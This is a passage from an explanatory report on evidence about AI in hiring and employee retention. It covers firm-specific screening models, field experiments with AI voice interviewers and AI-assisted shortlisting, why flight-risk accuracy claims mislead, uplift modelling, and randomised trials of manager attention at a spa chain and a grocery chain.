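Screening tools can widen or narrow gaps between groups, depending on how they work and what they replace. In an experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues (2025) found that leading language models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. By contrast, Avery, an economist at Monash University, reports a field experiment in which showing AI scores to human evaluators closed a gap that had disadvantaged women. American guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection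 rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Li and colleagues' figures imply that the recruiters interviewed Black and Hispanic applicants, taken together, at about 60% of the rate for White applicants. The conventional model would have cut this to about 22%. The exploring model would also have failed the four-fifths test, because it would have chosen Asian applicants at about 40% of the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit filed in California in 2023 against a large supplier of HR software, raises the question of whether suppliers may be liable as well as employers. In July 2024 the judge allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim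 collectively. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

### A model that works at only one firm

A supplier may tell an employer that its model has predicted retention accurately for other clients. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, tested whether such accuracy carries over from one employer to another. They studied three large clients of a Mexican hiring platform: a consumer-goods company that hires warehouse and delivery workers, a chain of coffee shops, and a retail chain that sells goods such as clothing. All three used the same questionnaire, in which a chatbot on WhatsApp asks people how far they agree with 42 statements. Six statements cover each of seven traits, such as diligence, collaboration and emotional control.

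Before a firm began to screen applicants with the questionnaire, the platform gave it to people hired in the usual way and recorded whether they stayed for more than 90 days. This produced data on 8,119 workers. Alidaee and colleagues had no access to the platform's own models, so they used these data to build a separate model for each firm. They then tested each model at all three firms by measuring how often it ranked a randomly chosen stayer above a randomly chosen leaver, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

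| | Consumer-goods company | Coffee chain | Retail chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with known outcomes | 1,682 | 3,123 | 3,314 |
| Stayed more than 90 days | 35.8% | 66.1% | 41.2% |
| Correct rankings by the consumer-goods company's model | 85.5% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| Correct rankings by the coffee chain's model | 48.5% | 89.1% | 47.3% |
| Correct rankings by the retail chain's model | 49.4% | 51.4% | 91.4% |

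Each model did very well on workers at its own firm whose data weren't used to fit it, but only about as well as chance at the other two firms. The firms' different retention rates can't explain this, because the test depends only on how a model ranks people.

Alidaee and colleagues used random forests, which average the results of many decision trees and can capture complicated combinations of answers. The models relied on these combinations. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a fixed weight for each answer, ranked only 53% to 58% of pairs correctly even within a firm. So no single profile of a reliable worker suited every employer. For instance, a higher score for emotional control generally went with better retention at the retail chain but worse retention at the coffee chain. Among applicants with middling scores, the change in retention associated with the same increase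 was 8 to 10 percentage points less favourable at the coffee chain than at the retail chain. The reason is unclear from the study, but the jobs, managers and local alternatives may all have differed.

This need not conflict with Autor and Scarborough's finding that a single test helped across 1,363 shops, because those shops belonged to one company and offered nearly identical jobs. Together, the two studies suggest that a screening tool may work across many sites of the same employer and still fail elsewhere. Employers should therefore ask suppliers for results from the employer's own workforce. Small firms may not have enough data for this, since even the smallest of the three Mexican models needed outcomes for 1,682 workers.

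The accuracy within each firm also needs some caution, because Alidaee and colleagues did not test whether a model built on one year's hires would work on the next year's. They split the workers into groups for fitting and testing without separating earlier from later hires. In another check, they divided each firm's workers at random into two halves and built a model from each. The two models' rankings of later applicants had a correlation of only 0.38 to 0.45. This is much higher than the slightly negative correlation between models from different firms, but it means that an applicant's rank could depend heavily on which past workers happened to be in the data.

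Selective labels also limit the result. The firms had hired all 8,119 workers through their existing process, and the models may do worse among applicants the firms would normally reject. The workers also answered the questions before the scores affected anyone's chances of being hired. When a job depends on the answers, applicants have more reason to agree that they always help colleagues and never leave a task unfinished.

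Alidaee and colleagues also applied all three models to 172,242 applications received after screening began. On average, the highest of an application's three predicted retention rates was 21.8 percentage points above the prediction for the firm that received it. About 30% of this gap arose because some firms keep more of their workers, whatever answers those workers gave. The rest arose because the models assessed the same person differently. The gain from sending applicants to the firm with the highest prediction is uncertain, because nobody observed what would have happened to these people at another firm, and picking the highest of three imprecise estimates tends to exaggerate the gain.

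The study has no retention data for anyone who applied after screening began. It therefore shows that the questionnaire could distinguish stayers from leavers among past hires, but not that turnover fell when the firms started to use it. Testing that would take a field experiment in which a firm ignored the scores for a random share of its applicants. The result would also depend on whether managers follow the scores, since Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that firms made worse hires when managers overrode a job test's recommendations.

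## What happens when AI conducts the job interview?

For entry-level call-centre work, an AI interviewer can gather enough information for recruiters to hire well. In a field experiment in the Philippines, Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants were more likely to get a job after talking to an AI voice agent than after talking to a human, and that those who started work were just as likely to stay for a month. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. But automated interviews may put applicants off. In tech hiring experiments, more than half of applicants dropped out when employers asked them to complete one.

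### The experiment in the Philippines

PSG Global Solutions, part of the outsourcing company Teleperformance, recruits customer-service staff for large American and European companies. From 7 March to 7 June 2025 it received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings with pay of about $280 to $435 a month. Call centres recruit constantly because they lose up to 60% of their staff a year, by American estimates, and many applicants apply to several recruiters at once. PSG therefore does little initial screening and tries to interview applicants before a rival makes them an offer.

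A computer program randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications. It sent 40,103 to the AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the applicant choose between the two in the other 13,396 cases.

The agent combines speech recognition, a large language model that composes its replies and questions, and software that turns the text into speech. At the start of the call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. The agent and the recruiters used the same interview guide, which has up to 14 topics, including commuting, shift work, career goals and past jobs. Both could ask follow-up questions, for instance about a gap in employment. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores and decided whether to offer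 a job. If a recruiter had conducted the interview, that same recruiter made the decision.

When the firm asked its recruiters to predict the results, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be worse than theirs and 48% expected lower retention. Only 13% expected higher retention.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) | +12% |
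| Accepted it | 1,104 (8.14%) | 3,604 (8.99%) | +10% |
| Started work | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) | +17% |

For every 1,000 applications, AI interviews led to about 54 hires who stayed at least a month, compared with 46 for human interviews. Gaps this large in job offers, starts or retention would very rarely occur by chance. The results hardly changed when Jabarian and Henkel allowed for differences between recruiters, job postings and weeks.

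These figures include the 7% of AI interviews in which the system broke down and a further 5% in which the applicant refused to talk to an AI. These lost applicants count against the AI because Jabarian and Henkel compared everyone the program had assigned to each interviewer.

The retention gain is much smaller among people who accepted an offer. Of these, 60.1% in the AI group were still employed after a month, against 56.5% in the human group, a relative difference of about 6%. The difference arises because accepters in the AI group were more likely to start the job (73.1% against 68.8%). Many people who accept an offer never start, because they miss the training or fail the client's checks. According to the counts in the table, 82% of those who started were still there a month later in both groups, so the 6% doesn't mean that the AI's hires stayed longer in the job. An article from Jabarian's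 university, Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, wrongly describes the 6% as a difference among people who had accepted an offer and started the job.

The AI interviewer helped the firm find more people who would turn up for work without lowering their retention, at least over the one month the study covers. People in both groups left for similar reasons. About 59% of leavers in each group resigned, and the employer dismissed the rest, mostly for absence or failed performance checks.

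### Did the AI collect better information?

Jabarian and Henkel think applicants got more offers because the AI collected more of the information that recruiters need. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, they call the mechanism "controlled variance", meaning that the AI's interviews follow a more consistent structure than human ones but still respond to the individual. If one recruiter always asks about night shifts and another often forgets, the firm can't fairly compare their applicants. An AI that raises the same topics with everyone removes some of this inconsistency.

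In the transcripts from 34,109 applications, the median AI interview covered nine topics and the median human interview covered five. About 42% of AI interviews were comprehensive, compared with 39% of human ones. An interview counted as comprehensive if it covered at least eight topics, the applicant was engaged, and it opened and closed naturally.

Jabarian and Henkel then looked at which features of an applicant's speech were associated with a job offer in the human interviews. Applicants whose interviews had more back-and-forth, or who used a richer vocabulary or more complex sentences, got more offers. Those who asked a lot of questions, or who often made short acknowledgements such as "okay", got fewer. The AI's interviews tended to have more of the features associated with offers and fewer of those associated with rejection.

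This is suggestive, but it may not explain the extra offers. The number of topics no longer predicted offers once the analysis controlled for test scores and other differences between applicants. Recruiters also ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the AI ended only 7% early for this reason. Some of the extra topics may therefore just reflect the AI continuing interviews that a recruiter would have ended.

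Recruiters may also have been more lenient towards people they hadn't spoken to themselves. They knew which applicants the AI had interviewed, and among those who applied in person they gave the AI's interviewees an average score of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for their own. The difference came entirely from more middle scores and fewer low ones. But if recruiters had simply lowered their standards, the extra hires should have been worse, and the steady 82% retention among starters is evidence against that.

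Better information should have led recruiters to rely more on interview scores after AI interviews, so it is harder to explain why they relied on them less. An increase of one standard deviation in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview, but only 7 after an AI one. Recruiters relied more on the English test instead. Jabarian and Henkel found that the drop was concentrated among recruiters who considered interviews more important than tests, which fits the idea that people trust a conversation more when they took part in it. Better information is still a plausible explanation for the extra offers, but the experiment randomised the interviewer as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of any one thing the interviewer did.

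### Were the new hires as productive?

The August 2025 version of the study had no data on how well hires did the job. The revised paper's abstract reports "no decline in the productivity of hired workers". According to Zhao and Wei, the researchers had performance records for only a subset of hires and used three measures, each drawn from a different set of monthly records. None showed a statistically significant or economically meaningful difference between the groups.

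Neither the abstract nor Zhao and Wei's description of the result gives the number of workers or the margins of error. A finding of no difference could rule out all but a small decline if it were based on records for a few thousand workers, but with records for only 200 it could be compatible with a fall large enough for any call-centre manager to notice. The workers with records may also be unusual, since people who leave in the first weeks have little time to build up a record.

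Jabarian and Henkel's research plan, published in March 2025, listed offers, starts and retention among the outcomes but no measure of productivity, so the productivity result is weaker evidence than the others. It gives no sign that the AI's hires were worse at the job, but it doesn't show that AI interviews raise productivity, and Jabarian and Henkel don't claim that it does.

Between the two versions, the lead author, Jabarian, also took an unpaid advisory post as Chief AI Economist at PSG Global Solutions. He started on 1 August 2025, after the experiment had finished, with a renewed five-year research partnership that gives him access to the firm's data. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes the interview experiment as the first of many planned studies. The 2025 paper discloses the post and states that the firm had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. Even so, a researcher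 who needs a company's data for the next five years has some reason to stay on good terms with it. The advance plan limits this concern for offers, starts and retention, but not for the productivity result, which appeared after he took the post.

### Faster interviews, slower decisions

The AI agent was available at any hour, so interviews happened sooner. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started work, the median wait for a first interview attempt was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a recruiter. But recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to review the AI's interviews and reach an offer, compared with 2.6 days after their own interviews. From application to first day at work, the process took 22 days with the AI and 19 without it.

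Whether the AI saves money depends mostly on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country such as the Philippines and that an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus a one-off $10,000 to set up the system. The number of interviews a firm needs before the AI pays for itself is

break-even number = $10,000 ÷ (cost of a human interview − cost of an AI interview)

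At the lowest AI price, the AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews in the Philippines. At the highest, it never does. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs an estimated $6.37, the AI pays for itself after just under 2,000 interviews at the lowest price. These are stylised estimates, not the firm's accounts. They leave out the cost of slower decisions and the value of the extra hires, which could easily matter more than a dollar or two per interview.

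### What applicants chose

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% of those who did so picked the AI. The share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among those who came to a recruitment centre, where a recruiter was on hand. Convenience is an obvious reason, since the AI agent could talk to them straight away. The procedure may also have steered them towards the AI, because the agent called people who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted.

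In a survey, applicants in both groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm to a friend, though they found the AI less natural to talk to. In the AI group, 3.3% reported gender discrimination by the interviewer, compared with 6.0% in the human group. This difference is encouraging but uncertain, because only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it and the figure for human interviewers rests on 22 reports. Applicants' impressions also don't show whether the recruiters treated men and women equally when they made their decisions.

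Applicants who picked the AI scored somewhat lower than those who picked a human on both the English test (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6) and the analytical test (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100). Employers can therefore learn something about an applicant from her choice of interviewer, before the interview begins. Jabarian and Reshidi explore the consequences in *Choice as Signal*, which uses data from the experiment to build a mathematical model of applicants and employers. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the model's predictions for three situations.

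In the first case, employers offer applicants a choice of interviewer but ignore what it reveals about them. Applicants pick the interviewer that will make them look better, and employers hire more people, including more who are poorly suited to the job, so workers gain at employers' expense. In the second, employers take the choice into account without applicants knowing. They hire more accurately, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. In the third, applicants choose knowing that employers will consider their choice. Employers and strong applicants then gain only slightly, and weak applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

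These results come from a model, and the experiment did not test any of the three policies. Recruiters handling remote applications couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or the program had assigned it, so they couldn't penalize anyone for the choice. An employer that wants to offer a choice as a courtesy could also hide it from recruiters, but if the model is right, offering the choice will lead to some worse hires.

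### An AI interview before the human one

In the Philippines, the AI replaced a human interviewer. Employers can also add an AI interview before shortlisting, to give recruiters more information than a CV provides. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *Better Together*, tested this in two experiments on micro1, an online recruitment platform. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1.

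The platform's AI interviewer asks about each skill a job requires, follows up on the answers and sets a short coding task for technical roles. It then rates each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". In the first experiment, all 1,108 candidates had completed this interview, but only some of the recruiters saw the AI report alongside the CV. A hiring manager who knew nothing about the experiment then interviewed the people on the recruiters' shortlists, and anyone who didn't attend was counted as failing. The pass rate was 46% for candidates shortlisted with the help of the AI report and 29% for those shortlisted without it.

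The gap of 17.5 percentage points has a large standard error, 8.5 points, because the recruiters shortlisted only 140 people and only 108 of them attended the final interview. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. Recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker CV scores but stronger demonstrated skills, which suggests that they used the extra information.

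The second experiment tested the whole process for one junior programming job. Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 25,536 applicants to a process that began with an AI interview and 8,957 to a conventional one. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and the pass rates correspond to 19 successes with the AI interview and 12 without it, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the AI interview made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Aka and colleagues estimate that having more applicants to choose from in the AI group could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points.

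The AI interview probably helped by checking the claims on candidates' CVs. About 21% of those who completed it had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no ability. An independent programmer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills and was harsher on the rest. In the platform's older records, the AI report improved predictions of who would pass the final interview much more for junior candidates than for experienced ones, whose CVs are already more informative. Aka and colleagues ran their experiments on junior technical jobs, so they expect their results to be close to the most an AI interview can add.

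Neither experiment compared the AI with a human interviewer at that stage, so these results don't show that an AI interviews better than a person. The outcome measured was also how candidates did in another interview, and people who talk well about programming may do well in both without being better programmers. The experiments included no data on retention or productivity after hiring.

Applicants bore most of the burden. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and three-quarters of the people invited in the second experiment never completed it. Those who did spent over 3,000 hours between them competing for 35 places on a shortlist. The dropouts had nearly the same CV scores as those who finished, and a model predicting who would pass showed no sign that they would have done worse, after adjusting for CVs and other known differences. They seem to have been looking less hard for work. Five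 months later, 16% of the dropouts listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of the people who had completed the AI interview and failed it. A long automated interview may therefore select for people who badly want a job rather than people who would be good at it.

### Recorded interviews drive applicants away

An employer can also replace the conversation with a recorded (or asynchronous) interview, in which applicants answer set questions on audio or video without a human or AI interviewer. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, an experiment by economists at Monash and two other universities, randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for real American jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators to three groups. One group had to complete a recorded interview, another had to complete a live online interview with a person, and a control group had no interview at this stage.

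Recorded interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points (about 53%), and live interviews reduced it by 17 points (20%). These figures imply that about 85% continued without an interview, 68% with a live one and 40% with a recorded one. The figure for live interviews is the least certain, because that group had only 94 people. Recorded interviews also put off the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one.

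AI assessment alone can't explain the loss, because the researchers had assigned about half of the recorded interviews to human assessors. In a separate experiment with over 600 people interested in such jobs, participants assumed that employers invite more candidates to recorded interviews than to live ones, so they rated their own chances lower. They also thought recorded interviews were less fair. An employer could easily address the worry about chances by telling applicants how many people it has invited.

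Commercial AI software and professional recruiters both scored 1,019 of the completed interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' career outcomes a year later, such as whether they had found a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how they rated later ones. They also gave candidates similar ratings, which made it harder to tell them apart. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores. An employer that adopts both the recorded format and the AI scoring may therefore lose some women because of the format but shortlist more of those who remain.

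Applicants in the Philippines resisted the AI agent much less, and 5% refused to talk to it. This could be because the call was short, the agent replied to what people said, and it replaced an interview that applicants would have faced anyway. The difference in jobs could also matter, because a programmer with other options can more easily withdraw. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian cautions that today's voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

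### Do applicants behave differently with an AI?

Some jobseekers stay away when they learn that AI is involved. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that a human would, or told nothing. The experiment tested matching, not interviews, so the effect may differ in size for interviews. Still, employers may lose applicants if their AI interviewer has to identify itself as AI, as the agent in the Philippines did.

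People who do take part also talk differently to an AI. The program in the Philippines assigned interviewers at random, so differences in the transcripts reflect the interviewer rather than the kind of person who ends up with an AI. Applicants asked the AI fewer questions and gave fewer of the small acknowledgements that keep a human conversation going. Some of this is probably a response to the AI's steady turn-taking. Asking fewer questions may have helped applicants, since recruiters made fewer offers to people who asked a lot of them, but it also means applicants learn less about a job they may be about to accept.

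This evidence is about the effects of talking to an AI, not of being judged by one, since applicants in both groups knew that a person would decide. If software made the decision, applicants would have more reason to guess which qualities it scores highly and to emphasize them. A score that worked well when people weren't trying to raise it could then become less accurate.

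## Does predicting who will quit reduce quitting?

No published randomised trial seems to have tested whether a flight-risk tool reduces quitting. In the closest experiment, managers at a Chinese spa chain talked privately with some of their workers. Quits fell more where managers talked with workers picked at random than where they talked with workers picked because they seemed unhappy, though the difference could be due to chance. At a grocery chain in Eastern Europe, managers reduced quits by a fifth to a quarter without software.

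### How a flight-risk model works

Developers build a flight-risk model from records of past employees, some of whom resigned. According to SHRM, the inputs typically include engagement, absences, time since the last promotion and changes in performance ratings, and sometimes commute length or LinkedIn activity. HR may then send managers a list of the employees with the highest risk scores, or report only each team's overall risk.

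Van Bekhoven (2017), in *Predicting voluntary employee turnover using core employee data*, built such a model for a company with just over 5,000 employees, using monthly records from Crunchr, which sells HR analytics software. The model predicted whether each employee would resign within the next six months. The records held only basic facts such as age, job title, manager and location, so van Bekhoven reconstructed the company's hierarchy and calculated, for example, how much each employee resembled their manager and how long ago they had last moved up a level. These variables improved the predictions considerably, but van Bekhoven still judged the predictions too weak for practical use. More data probably wouldn't have helped much, because the people who left looked too similar to those who stayed.

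Newer models use more information. Liu and Ge (2025), in *Employee Turnover Prediction*, used public career profiles to predict departures at many companies at once, accounting for the pull of competitors and the departure of similar colleagues. Their model outperformed several leading alternatives. They also estimated the savings for recruiters, who can use the predictions to approach people ready to move. A rival firm could therefore use the same forecasts to hire employees away.

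The way researchers test a model can make it look better than it is. *WELD* (2025) used data on the facial expressions of 27 people at work, 14 of whom left during the study. Using each person's first 30 active days, the best model ranked a leaver above a stayer 79% of the time. When the researchers used a method that accounts for how long people stay, the equivalent figure was 52%, barely better than chance. They suspect that the first result mostly reflected who had stayed long enough to be in the data. *Predicting Employee Turnover*, a comparison of 14 methods on nine datasets, found that earlier studies had used inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

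### What a claim of 95% accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that turn out right. When few people quit, a model can be very accurate just by predicting that almost everyone will stay. Two other measures show whether it finds the people who leave:

precision = flagged employees who quit ÷ all flagged employees

recall = flagged employees who quit ÷ all employees who quit

Suppose that a firm has 1,000 employees and 100 of them will quit. The table compares three invented models.

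| | Flags nobody | Flags few | Flags many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees flagged | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Flagged employees who quit | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| Flagged employees who stay | 0 | 20 | 130 |
| Leavers missed | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% | 35% |
| Recall | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The second model is 90% accurate but finds only 20 of the 100 leavers, while the third is less accurate but finds 70. Which is more useful depends on how the firm acts on the predictions. A 15-minute chat with 130 people who were going to stay anyway costs little, but giving them all a pay rise could be very expensive.

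In 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said the company could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *IBM predicts who's about to quit* (2019) reports the claim without giving the precision, the recall or the share of staff who left. BenefitsPRO's *IBM can predict when employees are planning to quit* (2019) says IBM had said little about how the technology worked.

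In van Bekhoven's data, between 6% and 9.4% of employees resigned within six months, so predicting that nobody would leave would have been about 91% to 94% accurate. At a company where 5% leave, the same prediction would match IBM's 95%. Even at the invented firm above, where 10% quit, a model with 95% accuracy could find all 100 leavers and raise 50 false alarms, or find only 50 leavers and raise none. IBM's figure could therefore come from an excellent model, a mediocre one or a useless one.

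Helen Poitevin, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told SHRM that she was sceptical of suppliers who claim 90% accuracy or better, and that 70% or 80% is generally what to look for. That benchmark also means little without the quit rate and the number of people flagged.

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of success once managers act on the predictions. If a manager persuades a flagged employee to stay, the prediction that she would leave is wrong. A tool that prevented most of the resignations it predicted would therefore look inaccurate, unless the firm left some flagged employees alone for comparison.

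### Who would stay if somebody helped?

To reduce quitting, an employer needs to know who is likely to leave, which of those people would stay if they got help, and what kind of help would work. A flight-risk score estimates only who is likely to leave.

IBM's head of HR, Diane Gherson, described a software engineer whose former classmates at IBM had been promoted when she had not. The system flagged her, she got more mentoring and more demanding assignments, and she stayed. She may well have been about to resign, but nobody knows whether she would have stayed anyway, or whether a promotion would have worked better than mentoring. IBM also urged managers to offer rises, recognition or promotions mainly to people with scarce skills, so comparing employees who got help with those who didn't would be misleading. Guenole and Feinzig, writing for IBM in *The Business Case for AI in HR*, concede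 that a company can't show beyond doubt that its returns come from an AI application, and they recommend using control groups.

An uplift model estimates how much help, such as a pay rise, would change each employee's chance of staying. This change is called uplift. Suppose that 60 out of 100 high-risk employees would quit without a pay rise and 58 would quit with one. Among 100 medium-risk employees, 20 would quit without a pay rise and 10 would quit with one. The uplift is 2 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the same spending prevents five times as many departures in the medium-risk group.

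To build an uplift model, a firm ideally starts by offering help to a random selection of employees. It then uses the model to compare how often people who got help quit with how often similar people who didn't get help quit, and to find the characteristics that go with a large difference. Some people may even have a negative uplift, because the attempt to keep them prompts them to think about leaving.

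*Segment Discovery* (2024) describes a randomised test of messages meant to keep an online business's customers. The company had been targeting customers with low retention scores, but messages to them tended to do more harm than good. Customers who were very likely to stay hardly reacted. In a similar test, *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports that choosing customers by estimated uplift, the effect an intervention is expected to have on them, raised retention by 2.35% relative to choosing them by retention score. These results are a reason to test risk-based targeting at work, but they can't replace such a test because an employee has much more at stake than a customer who gets a marketing email.

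Studies of employees rarely use random assignment. Rombaut and Guerry (2020) applied uplift modelling to existing HR records in *The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach*. They estimated that pay and recognition improved retention on average, while training and flexibility did not. But employers tend to reward people they value, and those people may have had other reasons to stay.

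Simulations depend on an even stronger assumption, that changing something that predicts quitting will change whether people quit. In *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (2017), researchers changed employees' details in a turnover model, as if the firm had introduced a retention programme, and recalculated the risk. They concluded that the firm could halve turnover by acting on 18% of its staff, but no employee took part in a programme. If people who change jobs within a firm tend to stay, the model will predict that moving more people reduces quitting, even if those people stayed because the firm moves its most committed staff.

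Most employers would struggle to collect better data on their own. By the standard sample-size formula, a firm would need about 3,200 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in quits from 10% to 8%. It would need many more to work out which employees benefit most.

### Talking to the unhappy or to anyone

Wu and Liu (2021), in *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, tested two ways of choosing which workers to help at a Chinese spa chain that lost about 13% of its workers every month, nearly all through resignation. The experiment ran from April to September 2019 in 157 stores, randomly divided into three groups of 52 or 53. In two groups, managers received a weekly list of about a quarter of the store's workers and had to talk privately with each for 15 to 20 minutes. The third group carried on as before.

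In the "directed" stores, the list contained the workers who had scored lowest in the previous week's surveys of mood and mental health. In the "random" stores, it contained workers chosen at random. Managers didn't know how the lists were made, and workers didn't know the lists existed. Managers completed 22,822 conversations, over 99% of those assigned, and the number and quality of conversations were similar in both groups.

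| Change compared with the control stores | Directed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly attrition | −7.9% (could be chance) | −13.9% |
| Store revenue | no effect | +6.6% |
| Job satisfaction | +0.19 standard deviations | +0.10 |
| Workers' rating of their manager | +0.14 standard deviations | +0.22 |
| Mental health | +0.13 standard deviations | no effect |

Wu and Liu conclude that random attention reduces turnover more than directed attention does. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because only random attention had a statistically significant effect, and that doesn't show that the two effects differ. Based on their standard errors, random attention plausibly reduced attrition by 1% to 27%, while the plausible range for directed attention runs from a 26% fall to a 10% rise. These ranges largely overlap, and the estimates differ by only 0.8 percentage points, which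 is less than either standard error. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that regular conversations reduce quitting, but it doesn't establish whom managers should talk to.

The revenue result is also puzzling, because neither the number of customers nor individual workers' sales rose in the random stores. Wu and Liu attribute the extra revenue to lower turnover costs, such as recruitment and training, but cutting those costs would raise profit, not revenue. One manager said the store no longer ran short of staff to serve customers. Better staffing could raise revenue, but it should also have increased customer visits.

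Wu and Liu explain the advantage of random attention by what workers infer about their manager's motives. Managers earn more when their team performs well, so a selfish manager has a reason to talk to a struggling worker but little reason to talk to one who is doing fine. A worker who is doing fine and gets a friendly chat can conclude that her manager cares about her. A struggling worker can't tell. In their mathematical model, attention makes staying more attractive by

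μ²/2 + β × μ × p

Here μ is how much the worker could improve, p is her belief that the manager is the caring type, and β is how much that matters to her. In Wu and Liu's numerical example, β is 2. The worker who is doing fine has μ = 0.2 and p = 1, so she gains 0.42. The struggling worker has μ = 0.4 but a p of only about 0.08, so she gains 0.14. If workers didn't care about motives (β = 0), the struggling worker would gain more and targeting would be the better policy.

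Wu and Liu later surveyed 4,031 people to check the explanation. When asked why a manager might talk to them at random, 55% said it would be out of genuine care, compared with 47% when asked about a manager who talks to them when they are down or unproductive. The difference supports the theory, but it is modest and comes from a hypothetical question.

Another possible explanation is that the unhappiest workers had already decided to leave. Wu and Liu reject this because upset workers who had a conversation within two weeks were about 26% less likely to quit. But a worker who resigns a few days after a bad shift has little time for that conversation, so some of the difference could arise even if talking had no effect.

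The experiment did not find that targeting people who report stress raised quitting, though Liu warns in a Rotman Insights Hub article, *The case for randomizing a manager's time and attention*, that such targeting "could actually backfire". Directed stores had somewhat lower attrition than the control stores, and their workers reported less stress and better mental health. Neither stress nor mental health clearly improved in the random stores. An employer that cares about its workers' well-being might reasonably prefer targeting.

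In a later version of the paper, the researchers estimate the overall effect of managers' attention at 1.7 percentage points, or 13%, and still find random choice more effective. They present the study as planned in advance, but they first registered it in June 2019, two months after it began, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Managerial Attention, Attrition, and Employee Productivity* (2019).

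The lists of workers whom managers were directed to talk to were based on survey answers, not machine learning, and those answers predicted quitting fairly weakly. A monthly survey score one point higher was associated with attrition only 1.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 13%. A good flight-risk model might direct managers to people much closer to leaving, which could make the talks more effective or lead to more talks with people who have already decided to go. The benefit may also shrink if an employer tells staff that software triggers these conversations, because, as Wu and Liu note, a worker who knew her manager was following orders would have no reason to think better of the manager.

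### When managers choose for themselves

Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2020), in *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance*, tested a much simpler approach at a chain of 238 grocery stores with 7,700 workers, where about 6% of cashiers quit each month. In September 2015 the chief executive and the head of HR wrote to the managers of 60 randomly chosen stores and asked them to "do what you can" to lower the quit rate, in particular by talking to their employees. Managers got no bonus for succeeding. Managers of another 60 stores received material about career opportunities to pass on to staff, and managers of 59 others received both the request and the material. The remaining stores were the control group.

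In the stores that got only the letter about quitting, the monthly quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter (1.5 to 2.3 percentage points). The effect lasted nine months and then faded. A reminder a year after the first letter reduced quits again, but only briefly. Combining the letter with career information took longer to work but then reduced quits about as much. Career information alone had only a weak effect that could be due to chance. Friebel and colleagues think it did little because few cashiers wanted a career at the firm.

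Sales did not change. Managers who got the letter spent about 20 minutes more per day on staff matters and that much less with customers. The cashiers who stayed may have served customers better, but the managers' time away from the shop floor seems to have cancelled out any gain. The firm did save on hiring and training.

Surveys suggest that managers gave extra attention to the cashiers they thought most likely to quit, such as new hires and people with private problems. Quits still fell, which shows that focusing on people at risk can be part of an approach that works. The experiment didn't compare this with random attention, so it doesn't contradict Wu and Liu.

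The letter also gave the managers a rough forecast by mentioning that half of those who leave do so in their first few months. At the spa chain, too, more than half of new workers quit within three months. Any manager can follow the rule "talk to the new people" without software, so a flight-risk model is worth buying only if it does better. Brian Kropp of Gartner, which had IBM as a client, said such systems were "still better than a manager guessing", but that it was somewhat unknown how well they predict and whether the suggested actions work. The grocery managers' guesses were good enough to cut quits substantially. Managers with longer tenure achieved larger reductions, perhaps because they knew their staff better. The effect disappeared in stores where the manager changed, perhaps because the new managers, who had probably never seen the letter, did not know to act on it.

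### Flight-risk tools in use

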